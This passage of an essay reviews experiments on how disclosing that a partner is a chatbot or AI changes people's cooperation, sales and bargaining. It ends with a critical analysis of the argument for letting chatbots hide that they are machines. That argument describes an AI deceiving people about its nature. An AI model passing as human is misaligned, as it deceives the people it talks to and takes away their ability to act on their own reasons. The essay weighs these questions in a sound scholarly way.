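When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as its inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, labeling bots as bots reduced cooperation with them by only about a fifth.

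Many customers never heard the offer, because more than 56% hung up after the disclosure. But hang-ups alone can't explain the 79.7% drop in sales. If those who hung up had been as likely to buy as everyone else, losing them would have reduced sales by 56%, so the remaining customers must have bought less than half as often as they would have without the disclosure (0.203 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.46). Luo and colleagues also report that the disclosure still reduced sales after they accounted for hang-ups. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot.

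The label therefore reduced people's willingness to continue, their effort in the conversation and the number of sales. But sales measure the company's success, and the experiment does not show whether customers who turned down the loan were worse off. In the market for expert services described earlier, consumers earned more when disclosure led them to avoid a selfish machine.

The researchers also varied the timing of disclosure. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists disclosure at the beginning, after the conversation and after the purchase. Leeuwis reports that the chatbot sold almost as well as proficient workers when it disclosed only after customers had decided, but did worse when it disclosed at the end of the conversation. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way to soften the effect.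 However, disclosure after a decision can't influence it, so the good sales figures don't show that customers accept chatbots that identify themselves late.

### Truck drivers looking for loads

A similar experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller effect. A chatbot for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, called 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a load. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI, and whether it used interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "uh". The calls took place before the end of 2022, so this chatbot also predates current voice systems.

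The table shows estimates for a driver with the model's baseline characteristics, based on the regression coefficients in Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| Chatbot's voice and introduction | Driver responded | Driver intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, not disclosed | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections and fillers, not disclosed | 92% | 49% |
| Interjections and fillers, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

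With the plain voice, disclosure lowered the response rate by 11 percentage points but had no significant effect on call length or drivers' intention to take the load. The 95% confidence interval for intention runs from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher. All three analyses cover the same 10,703 drivers, so they appear to include those who hung up. If so, disclosure mainly put off drivers who would have turned the load down anyway.

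The loan customers were less willing to buy even if they stayed on the line. The drivers may have reacted differently because they were looking for work and the call committed them to very little. When drivers asked about the price, the chatbot said someone would discuss it with them later. It only had to pass on a few facts, so they had less reason to worry about its knowledge or empathy.

*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, concludes that companies can disclose their chatbots and make up for the lost responses with human-like speech. The results support this, since drivers responded to the disclosed chatbot with fillers about as often as to the undisclosed one without them. But disclosure still roughly halved the odds of a response with either voice. The drop was only 5 to 6 percentage points with the human-like voice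 because nearly everyone responded to it when the chatbot was undisclosed. Similarly, the smiles and comments in the games made people more cooperative without clearly narrowing the gap between human and machine partners.

The wording of the disclosure may also have contributed to the effect. In the sample recordings, the disclosing chatbot first called itself an "AI customer service" from the company and then "the dispatcher". The other chatbots said only that they were the dispatcher. Some drivers may have hung up because they expected a customer service call, not because they disliked talking to a machine.

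### When customers already know

Disclosure could have such a large effect on the loan customers because almost none of them would otherwise have realized they were talking to a machine. People who type to a chatbot today often already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. A third saw no label, a third saw an AI label, and a third read about the chatbot's persuasive intent. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label. People therefore learned almost nothing from an AI label, but the disclosure of persuasive intent gave them new information and made the chatbot less persuasive.

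Even a warning about a chatbot's aims may not deter people, though. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which one in five products was sponsored. With ordinary search results, participants picked a sponsored product 22% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When a chatbot actively promoted these products, more than half picked one, even though they had been warned that it would.

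Newer field experiments in commerce are often larger but test something different. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes a test with 44,000 consumers who contacted an online retailer with questions before buying. The test compared the retailer's existing service with the same service plus generative AI. The result combines the effect of the chatbot's abilities with any effect of customers knowing that it is a chatbot, so it can't be used to check the finding by Luo and colleagues.

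Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied the opposite disclosure, telling customers that humans are involved. Some companies use a chatbot for simple requests and have employees take over difficult ones in the same chat window. In a field experiment and an online experiment, customers who were told about the employees wrote more as they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests by itself, so the employees had more work.

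Shechtman and Horowitz had also found that people put more social effort into a conversation when they thought their partner was human. In customer service, this extra effort made the outcome worse for the company. Short, blunt messages may suit a chatbot better, so being curt with one is not always a problem.

Disclosure can also change how customers judge the service, according to earlier studies summarised by Gnewuch and colleagues. Castelo and colleagues found that customers rated a disclosed chatbot's service lower because they assumed the company was cutting costs. Grimes and colleagues found that disclosure lowered customers' expectations of the conversation, which made it easier for the chatbot to exceed them.

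### Bargaining over 12 points

In a negotiation, each side can again gain at the other's expense. The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues shows how supposed AIs came to earn about 18% less than supposed humans. Any two of the three players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at first, but its value fell to zero over two minutes, so delay hurt everyone. Players could propose divisions but not chat.

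The participants labelled as AIs were really people, and nobody knew their own label, so they had no reason to bargain differently except in response to how the others treated them. The next table shows the averages for mixed groups.

| | Appeared as human | Appeared as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings per round when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |
| Earnings per round overall | £0.88 | £0.73 |

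Worse terms account for 71% of the gap in earnings, and exclusion from deals for the other 29%. An earlier experiment with the same structure found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. In this one, people were quite willing to make deals with supposed AIs but gave them less. Opening offers to supposed AIs were 0.7 points lower than those to supposed humans. Even when all three players accepted the same division, the supposed AIs earned about 12 pence less per round. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

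The label affected how the money was divided more than how much there was to share. Players earned 77 pence per round in groups where everyone appeared as AI and 81 pence where everyone appeared as human. Little of the disadvantage of appearing as AI would therefore show up in a group's total earnings. Little would show up in a count of how often AIs took part in agreements, either.

A real AI negotiator could do better or worse than these players. It could argue for more after a low opening offer, or it might bargain so badly that a low offer would be justified. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people and AIs respond alike in negotiations. It proposes giving an AI negotiator a fixed personality and having it face both people and other AIs. That would show how people and AIs respond to the same negotiator. To find out whether disclosing that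 it is an AI costs the negotiator money, researchers would also have to vary whether people think it is human.

### An expert called Alice

In teamwork, everyone benefits when a partner does well. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled a different part of its movement and saw only part of the scene. Ten teams consisted of three participants. In 12 other teams, two participants flew with "Alice", an expert experimenter whom they believed to be an advanced AI.

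Although Alice knew the task well, her teams passed through fewer rings than the human teams (p = 0.0001). The difference was clear at the intermediate and hard levels but not at the easy one. Alice's teammates also talked less and moved their controls more often than people in the human teams, although she used her own controls about as much as a human teammate. Less talk can't fully explain the poor results, because the gap also appeared in trials where nobody was allowed to speak (p = 0.002).

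Over three sessions, participants came to trust Alice more and find her more helpful, but their teams did worse than the human ones. Trust in a teammate is therefore a poor measure of how well the team performs. *Human–AI collaboration* describes a similar mismatch in a shared game where every partner was an AI. People preferred partners that took account of their intentions and let them contribute, and a partner's productivity did not strongly predict how much they liked it.

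The experiment with Alice is suggestive, but the teams differed in more than the label. The third member of the human teams was a beginner, while Alice was an expert trained to behave consistently in every trial. Expertise should have helped, but a partner who doesn't adapt can be hard to work with. The two kinds of team also had different participants and took part in separate phases of the study. To isolate the label's effect, the same expert would also have to fly with teams who were told that this teammate was human.

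### Advertisements written with a partner

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) had a much larger sample but did not vary the label. Ju and Aral gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another participant or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and partners could chat and edit the same text and images. Participants learned whether their partner was a person or an AI only after the task.

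People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, and more of these were about the task. They made 73% fewer edits themselves, and their partner did 58% of the writing, compared with 50% in human pairs. They produced 50% more advertisements per person, though this may partly be because both members of a human pair had to confirm each one, whereas the AI could not submit any. Raters scored the AI teams' text 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.1 points lower. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, they found no significant difference in click rates between those made by AI teams and those made by human pairs.

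These are the effects of working with this AI, including any effect of what people guessed about it. Ju and Aral report that 94.5% of people with an AI partner recognised it, but this includes those who chose the midpoint of the scale, who may have been unsure. They also found that people who recognised the AI wrote to it more, which they interpret as a sign that recognition helps people adapt to a machine.

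Their own results for human pairs make that interpretation doubtful. Among people with an AI partner, those who thought it was an AI sent about 16 more messages than those who took it for a person. If that belief made people write more, it should have done so in human pairs too, but there, people who suspected an AI sent about 5 fewer messages than those who believed their partner was human. Longer chats may have given the AI away, while human partners who said little may have seemed like machines. Few people took the AI for a person, so the comparison among those with AI partners is also imprecise.

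The crossed design from the second section would avoid this problem, and researchers have already used it outside economic games. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, some participants saw an AI's answers but believed they came from another participant, while others saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. Using this design in Ju and Aral's task would show whether people hand over more of the writing because they think their partner is a machine or because that partner writes well.

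## How large and how reliable the effect is

One loan chatbot lost most of its sales when customers were told it was a bot. A bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but an AI label made no visible difference in a group of three people and one program. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, can show whether these results have anything in common. The broadest one on this subject is in a review by Zhou and colleagues, who searched four databases in February 2024 and pooled 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024.

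The meta-analysis included only studies in which the human and the machine had the same role and performed equally well. In one, participants gave an impromptu speech and got feedback from either a robot or a person. Both followed the same script, and the person practised matching the robot's pace. Partners could still differ in voice and appearance, so not every study isolates the effect of the human or machine label. The final version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), covers the same 146 studies, none from after February 2024.

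### Less generous, but just as trusting

The results in the table are for behaviour, though moral engagement also includes feelings such as guilt. Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples. A negative value means people showed less of the behaviour with a machine.

| Response | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
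| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | 13 | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Task performance | 23 | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Based on the figure for prosocial behaviour, a randomly chosen person with a human partner would be more generous than a randomly chosen person with a machine partner about 68% of the time. For strategic behaviour it would be 52%, barely above the 50% expected if the type of partner made no difference. The gap between the two categories is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

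The machine penalty concerns cooperation in social dilemmas, so its estimated size depends on whether Zhou and colleagues classified the prisoner's dilemma as prosocial or strategic economic behaviour. They count giving in dictator games as prosocial, but the prisoner's dilemma better fits their definition of strategic economic behaviour because each player has to anticipate what the other will do. If they classified it that way, the average penalty in games like it is small, and the large gap comes from situations in which people simply give.

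For a yes-or-no choice where about half of people say yes, a g of 0.2 is a gap of ten percentage points. On that scale, the estimate for strategic behaviour is about 4 points less cooperation with machines, with an interval from 9 points less to half a point more. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favour no effect by about 4 to 1. But the alternative the researchers tested gives half its weight to effects larger than 0.7 in either direction, so the Bayes factors are evidence against a large effect but not against one of 4 points.

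An average can also hide large differences between games. In the American experiments by Karpus and colleagues, the gap for second players in the trust game was about −0.9 on this scale. It was about −0.27 in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, −0.16 in the stag hunt, and +0.09 for first players in the trust game. These numbers average about −0.3, which is close to the result for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken but far from the results for both roles in the trust game. Zhou and colleagues found only modest variation among the strategic results, but variation is hard to detect when most studies are small.

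Zhou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference between AI and humans in persuasion, and an older one in which virtual figures had more social influence when a human controlled them. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies with 82,751 participants and found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. Some of those studies examined AI that replaced humans, and others examined AI that companies added to a process that had none. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) point out that research on customers mostly measures attitudes such as trust, and less often behaviour. None of these analyses estimates the effect of a label in social dilemmas.

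### Looks and imagination

Zhou and colleagues tested what makes the gap in people's impressions of their partners larger or smaller, and two of the findings help in judging what a label does. They did not test this for prosocial or strategic behaviour, because the results in those categories did not vary significantly more than expected by chance.

When the machine and the human looked different, people liked the machine less (g = −0.54, 17 studies) and thought it less competent (−0.61, 15 studies). When the two looked the same, the gaps were much smaller and no longer significant (−0.06 and −0.17). Studies with matched appearance come closest to changing only the label, so the label alone may have little effect on people's impressions. However, the two sets of studies probably differed in other ways too, since a physical robot is hard to match with a person.

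It also matters whether people interact with a partner or only imagine doing so. In five studies, people who read about a machine or a person and imagined dealing with it rated the machine much lower on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (−0.71). In 12 studies with live interaction, there was no such gap (0.08). The gap in responsibility was also larger in imagined interactions (−0.63) than in live ones (−0.19). But only three of the responsibility studies were live, and they all took place in laboratories, while the imagined ones all ran online. Surveys that ask people how they would react to a chatbot may therefore exaggerate their dislike of it. This is less of a problem for the economic games, in which people made real choices and usually played for money.

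### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose that 50% of people cooperate with a partner labelled human and 40% with one labelled a bot, and that each participant makes one choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an experiment needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

people in each group, or 770 in all. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% limit for a two-tailed test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The next part of the formula measures how much individual choices vary, and the last is the square of the difference.

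The median study in the meta-analysis had about 116 participants. An experiment that split that many people into two groups of 58 would have only a 19% chance of detecting the ten-point effect. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With 58 people per group, a difference must be at least 18 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is ten points, the significant results will average about 23. With 100 people per group, as in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken experiments by Karpus and colleagues, the threshold is about 14 points. The 13-point gaps they found are close to that threshold, so the true gaps could well be smaller. The 41-point gap in the trust game may be somewhat too large, but it is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance can't plausibly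 explain it.

Having each person make several choices reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point, because more choices don't remove the differences in how cooperative people are. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where each person made ten choices, individual cooperation rates typically differed from the average by about 33 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a ten-point difference between groups takes about 170 people per group, and the experiment had 144. Testing each person under both labels would take only about 85 people in total if their cooperation rates under the two labels had a correlation of 0.5, but seeing both labels may lead people to treat the partners more differently than they otherwise would.

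When people play in groups, they influence one another, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Godazgar and colleagues planned for 2,000 participants because that would give about 666 bargaining groups and a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Few other experiments had that much power. If the average effect in strategic games is only 4 points, an experiment in which each person makes one choice would need about 2,100 people per condition to detect it reliably.

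### The main experiments side by side

In the table below, "label" means participants read different descriptions of their partner, and "partner" means they played with different kinds of partner and knew it. Negative numbers mean machines got less cooperation or a worse result, and "points" are percentage points.

| Experiment | Game or task | What varied | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
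| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Label and partner, crossed | 698 | −10 points |
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Partner, similar play | about 200 | −13 points |
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Trust game, second player | Partner, similar play | 150 | −41 points |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Trust game, second player; prisoner's dilemma | Partner, similar play | 600 in all | −10 points; +1 point |
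| Blonski and colleagues | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, first move | Partner, imitating people | 1,847 in all | −11 to −23 points |
| von Schenk and colleagues | Dividing money | Partner and who got its earnings | 899 | −6 to −21 points |
| Dvorak and colleagues | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Person or ChatGPT deciding | 2,905 in all | −7 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Label | 30 | −6 points |
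| *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* | One-shot prisoner's dilemmas | Label, with a gender | 402 | −3 points, not significant |
| Wang and colleagues | One-shot prisoner's dilemmas with messages | Partner | 576 | −4 (fair agents, not significant), −17 (cooperative), −27 (selfish) |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with chat | Partner | 108 | +8 points, borderline |
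| Maggioni and Rossignoli | Prisoner's dilemma, second round | Partner, person or robot | 305 | −18 points; −11 after a comment |
| Makovi and colleagues | Public goods game, three supposed machines | Label | 1,988 in all | −16% of endowment; about 0 with rewards and punishments |
| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | Public goods game, one supposed AI | Label | 236 | −0.4% of endowment, not significant |
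| *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* | Game like chicken, 20 opponents | "Bots" or "Players" | 1,997 | about 1 point, negligible |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Bargaining in threes | Label | 2,234 | −18% of earnings |
| Luo and colleagues | Loan offer by phone | Disclosure | over 6,200 | −80% of sales |
| Xu and colleagues | Freight offer by phone | Disclosure | about 11,000 | −11 points in responses; no clear change in intention |

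Most of the differences are negative, but counting them is a poor way to judge the effect of the label, because several experiments compared partners who also behaved differently. The selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have discouraged cooperation however they were labeled.

### Why the effect looks robust

Large experiments are the least likely to find a significant effect by luck and overstate its size, and several of the largest found that people treat machines worse. The bargaining experiment is a good example because Godazgar and colleagues preregistered their predictions and used human players in every position. They estimate that appearing as human was worth 15 pence per round (95% confidence interval 11 to 19 pence), which is close to a medium effect (d = 0.44).

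The meta-analysis's results for prosocial behaviour are also consistent with each other. Their average hardly depends on the method of analysis, and the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues removed outliers. Wang and colleagues cite reports that, outside the laboratory, drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to a human driver. Similarly, people playing the game of chicken took advantage of a partner they expected to give way.

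The null results are often less conclusive than they seem. Some of the experiments were too small, some hid individual behaviour, and in others the machine's better play may have offset the effect of the label. The measured effect also shrinks when participants doubt the label.

### Why it looks fragile

The average gap in strategic games is small and may be zero. No one appears to have repeated the best-controlled experiment, the crossed one by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Some researchers who expected an effect did not find one. The preregistered prediction in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* was that an AI label would reduce cooperation, but the effects were already close to zero in a pilot study.

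Several positive results also depend on choices in the analysis, such as the one-tailed tests that Karpus and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the bargaining experiment, players kept slightly more points for themselves in two-player deals with a supposed AI than with a supposed human. The p-value is 0.044 in the one-tailed test that Godazgar and colleagues had preregistered and 0.089 in a two-tailed test, and they conclude that the data do not support the prediction. The gap in overall earnings is much larger and doesn't depend on which test is used. But only 2,234 of the 3,249 people who joined a bargaining group remained in the analysis, and the published counts don't show whether more people dropped out under one label than the other.

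Journals may also be more willing to publish a difference than a null result. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this, but they only checked categories with at least ten studies. This excluded prosocial behaviour, which has the largest gap of the behaviours in the table above but only nine studies. By comparison, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* cites a meta-analysis of gender and cooperation that covers 272 studies. Adding nine unpublished studies of similar size that found no difference would halve the average gap in prosocial behaviour from −0.65 to about −0.32, and adding about 20 would reduce it to −0.2.

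Several of the experiments also share an author, so they are not fully independent of one another. Talal Rahwan is an author of the crossed experiment, the experiments by Makovi and colleagues, and the one by Wang and colleagues. Taha Yasseri is an author of the bargaining experiment, the gender experiment, and the public goods experiment with one supposed AI. However, both have published null results as well as positive ones, so there is no obvious bias towards finding a machine penalty.

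### What separates the positive results from the null ones

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different decisions as measures of the same thing. People usually rely on a machine about as much as on a person, but they are less willing to give up money for its benefit. This distinction fits both the meta-analysis and the two roles in the trust game. It also fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which students rated the fair agents about as intelligent as humans but clearly less able to feel (d = −0.46). The main exception is the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people trusted ChatGPT less but returned almost as much to the person it represented.

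That exception suggests that the effect also depends on whether a person stands to lose. People were much more generous to a machine when another participant received its earnings, and the label made little difference in groups that included other humans. In the bargaining experiment, however, the gap was nearly the same when participants read that the AI was acting for someone. Godazgar and colleagues narrowly failed to show that the two gaps were equivalent (p = 0.051), so having a human beneficiary could still reduce the gap moderately.

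The label's effect also depends on whether people can single out the machine. In the herding experiment and the public goods game with one supposed AI, they couldn't, and the label had no visible effect. In the bargaining experiment they could, and they made the AI worse offers than the human beside it. The gap in earnings was 22 pence when two of the three players appeared as human and 12 pence when two appeared as AI, which counts against the idea that a human majority protects machines from worse treatment. Such a majority may protect a machine only when people have to treat the whole group alike.

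The gap can disappear when cooperation serves people's own interests and the machine makes this clear. In the repeated game with GPT-5.2, players could agree with it on a plan that benefited both, and they cooperated with it at least as much as with another person. Repetition without talk is not enough, since people cooperated less with known machines in the repeated games run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and by Blonski and colleagues.

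These conditions fit most of the results, but they come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. They also don't explain why Japanese participants exploited an AI less than Americans did in the same game. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* says research increasingly examines which conditions produce different outcomes. The most useful experiments would vary two of these conditions at once, such as who receives the machine's earnings and whether players can single it out.

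### Doubts, wording and familiarity

In the bargaining experiment, 9% of participants said they had doubted that the supposed AIs were AI. Doubt about "human" partners may be a bigger problem. In Ferraz and Houf's auction experiment, 61% of the people with a supposed human opponent later guessed that it was an AI. If that many people who read "human" played as though they were facing a bot, a ten-point label effect would shrink to about four points.

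Excluding participants who doubted the label doesn't solve the problem. Researchers usually ask about doubts after the game, when a partner's odd behaviour may have caused them, so the participants who remain may have had different experiences under the two labels. Better designs would let participants meet their human partners, or use truthful labels with a machine that imitates people, as Blonski and colleagues did.

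Results also vary with how the instructions describe the machine. Makovi and colleagues referred to "computer programs that make decisions", while Godazgar and colleagues described AI agents trained on human gameplay. These phrases may suggest machines with different abilities and different people behind them. In the auction experiment, only the AI "trained to play optimally" lowered prices, which suggests that a few words in the instructions could explain why two experiments got different results.

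There is little sign so far that people treat machines better as they get used to them. The gap didn't shrink over 50 rounds in the crossed experiment, and it tended to grow over ten games in the one by Blonski and colleagues. Prior use of ChatGPT made no significant difference in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues found no study of generative AI that met their criteria, so their averages describe reactions to older systems. They found no reliable effect of publication year, but they didn't test for one in prosocial or strategic behaviour.

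Comparing older and newer experiments doesn't help much either. The gap in the prisoner's dilemma was 13 points in the 2021 paper by Karpus and colleagues and 3 points in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, which Karpus co-wrote. The 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two results. The newer experiment also took place in another country and gave the partners genders.

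Even a real decline in the effect would be hard to interpret. As chatbots become more common, more participants may suspect that a partner labeled human is really a bot, and the measured effect of the label would shrink even if people treated known machines as they did before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat an older experiment with its original instructions and pay participants to guess whether their partner is human before they play.

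## Whether the evidence justifies letting chatbots hide what they are

If people cooperate less with a machine once they know what it is, its designer could avoid the problem by not telling them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by asking whether society should permit this. They left the question open, but their discussion contains most of an argument for saying yes:

1. Disclosure lowers cooperation.
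2. The people who would be deceived value the cooperation that disclosure costs them.
3. No honest remedy works as well as concealment.
4. People could agree in advance to be deceived.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. For example, if only the machine's owner gains from the extra cooperation, people have no reason to agree to be deceived.

### How the premises hold up

Disclosure lowers cooperation in some settings. When bots were labelled, cooperation with them fell by about ten percentage points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the loan chatbot lost most of its sales. But the label made little difference in several group experiments. Concealment can only help if people take the unlabelled machine for a human, and 98% of people who discussed policy with an unlabelled chatbot knew what it was.

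It is less clear that the people deceived would benefit. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that participants who cooperated more also earned more, but this depends on the game. In the American trust game run by Karpus and colleagues, second players earned 70 points by cooperating and 100 by exploiting their partner. If hiding the AI had raised the share who cooperated from 34% to the 75% seen with human partners, the average second player would have earned about 12 points (25 cents) less. The AI would have gained about 29 points, which would have benefited nobody.

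Even in a repeated game, most of the benefit can go to the machine. Steady mutual cooperation with Blonski and colleagues' "optimizer" would have earned people only 3 more points per round and the algorithm 34 more. In Erlei's market for expert services, consumers were better off when they knew a model was selfish and could avoid it.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested only one remedy that didn't involve deception, the sentence advising people to treat the bot like a human, and it failed. Later experiments had more success with openly identified machines that proposed a plan or acted fairly, with a combination of rewards and punishments, and with telling people that another person would receive the machine's earnings.

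These remedies may still work less well than concealment, because many of them would also help a chatbot that hides what it is. In the calls to truck drivers, human-like speech made up for the effect of disclosure, but an undisclosed chatbot with the same speech got a response rate about five points higher still. An honest remedy can still make concealment hard to justify, because the company then has to ask whether those five points are worth deceiving every driver it calls.

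### Consent without asking

A machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree on a public policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances, without asking for consent each time. They insist that the choice belongs to the people the machines would deceive. Intagliata, in *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us*, quotes Talal Rahwan making the same point: "they are the ones who ultimately have to make that choice."

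The experiment measured how participants played, but not whether they would have accepted the deception in return for better results. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether a policy of allowing such deception would be ethical or socially acceptable.

Even if most people supported letting chatbots hide what they are, the policy would deceive those who opposed it. Companies could avoid this by asking each person's permission long before any conversation. A bank, for example, could let customers choose in their account settings whether it may call them using chatbots that don't identify themselves. Agreeing wouldn't tell customers which calls came from chatbots, but it would give them reason to wonder about every caller afterwards, which could remove much of the benefit.

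### The comparison with blind auditions

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare their proposed policy to blind auditions. Major orchestras had musicians play out of the jury's sight, mainly to reduce discrimination against women. This also let the orchestras hire good players whom a prejudiced jury would have rejected. The researchers suggest that if people accept not knowing whom they are hiring, they might also accept not knowing whether they are dealing with a machine.

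The comparison with blind auditions shows that giving up information can be reasonable. An orchestra that knows its jury is biased can decide in advance to hide the players from it, and nobody has to consent again at each audition. Someone who thinks their own reaction to machines is a harmful habit might similarly want not to be told when they are dealing with one.

The researchers themselves point out one way the comparison with blind auditions fails. A blind audition is fairer to the musicians as well as better for the orchestra, but nobody owes fairness to a machine. Hiding that a chatbot is a machine therefore serves only efficiency, and may be disrespectful to the people it deceives.

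Hiding a chatbot differs from a blind audition in other ways too. A jury knows that it can't see the player, whereas someone who hears a bot say "um" on the phone may not realise that anything is hidden. The orchestra also chooses the screen and benefits from it, while a company that hides its chatbot makes the choice for its customers. And a violinist's gender has no bearing on how well she plays, but if a partner is a machine, there may be nobody who loses money when it is exploited, and it may be more or less likely to cheat than a person.

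A closer equivalent would be a notice that the partner may be either a person or a machine. People would know they were missing information, and nobody would have told them anything false. Dvorak and colleagues tested something similar in the hidden version of their experiment, where people often treated a partner who might be using ChatGPT much as they treated a known human. Such a notice might keep some of the benefits of concealment, at least while people continue to respond this way.

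### Autonomy and manipulation

The objection from autonomy is that people who don't know they are dealing with a machine can't act on their own reasons for treating machines differently. Some of those reasons are good, for example that nobody would receive the money a machine earns. In such a case, concealment gets people to do something they had good reason to refuse, rather than correcting an error.

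The bot in the 2019 experiment was designed to reach mutual cooperation, but a program that passes as human could also use people's trust to sell a bad loan or run a romance scam. A law that allowed only beneficial concealment would require someone to judge each system's purpose, and the people talking to it, who are best placed to notice a problem, would not know there was a machine to complain about. Compliance with a general duty to disclose is easier to check. Google, whose Duplex assistant started the controversy, promised to launch it with disclosure built in.

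### Doubt about who is human

Karpus and colleagues ask whether it might sometimes be legitimate to let AI pass as human to increase cooperation. They warn that this could backfire because people who can't be sure a partner is human may start to exploit real humans too, though they did not test this.

A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that a share *b* of all partners are machines, and that people cooperate ten points less with a partner they know to be a machine. When nobody's nature is disclosed, people act as if a share *s* of their partners were machines, and their cooperation falls in proportion to *s*. Compared with a world of truthful labels that everyone believes, hidden machines get 10(1 − *s*) points more cooperation and humans get 10*s* points less. The average change is

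*b* × 10(1 − *s*) − (1 − *b*) × 10*s* = 10(*b* − *s*)

Concealment therefore raises overall cooperation only if people act as if machines were rarer than they are. If 30% of partners are machines and people act as if 10% were, average cooperation rises by 2 points. If they act as if half were machines, it falls by 2 points. If they act on the true share, the average stays the same, but people cooperate less with humans and more with machines.

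This is a problem for a public policy of allowing hidden machines, because a public that had agreed to them would expect them. The policy could still raise cooperation if people kept giving unknown partners the benefit of the doubt, as many did in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. But those people played a few one-shot games in early 2023 or soon after, and they might become less lenient after years of dealing with machines that pose as people.

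### When people find out

Some people will discover that they have been deceived, and anyone arguing for concealment has to consider how that discovery affects their later behavior. None of the experiments described so far appears to have measured this. Researchers have told participants at the end of a study whether their partner was human, and Luo and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself after the purchase, but the reported results don't show whether people later became less cooperative with that company, with machines or with other people.

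Even a modest drop in later cooperation could cancel the benefit of concealment. Suppose that concealment raises the chance of cooperation by ten percentage points in one interaction, and that one person in five finds out. If those people are then ten points less likely to cooperate in each of their next five interactions, the average loss is 0.2 × 5 × 10 = 10 points, which equals the whole gain. These numbers are only illustrative, but an experiment limited to a single game would miss any such loss, so it can't settle whether concealment increases cooperation overall.

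Researchers could measure the later harm by having people play with a disguised bot, telling half of them that it was a bot, and then giving everyone a new partner. A control group that knew about the bot from the start would separate the effect of discovering a deception from the effect of having played with a machine.

### The law in the European Union

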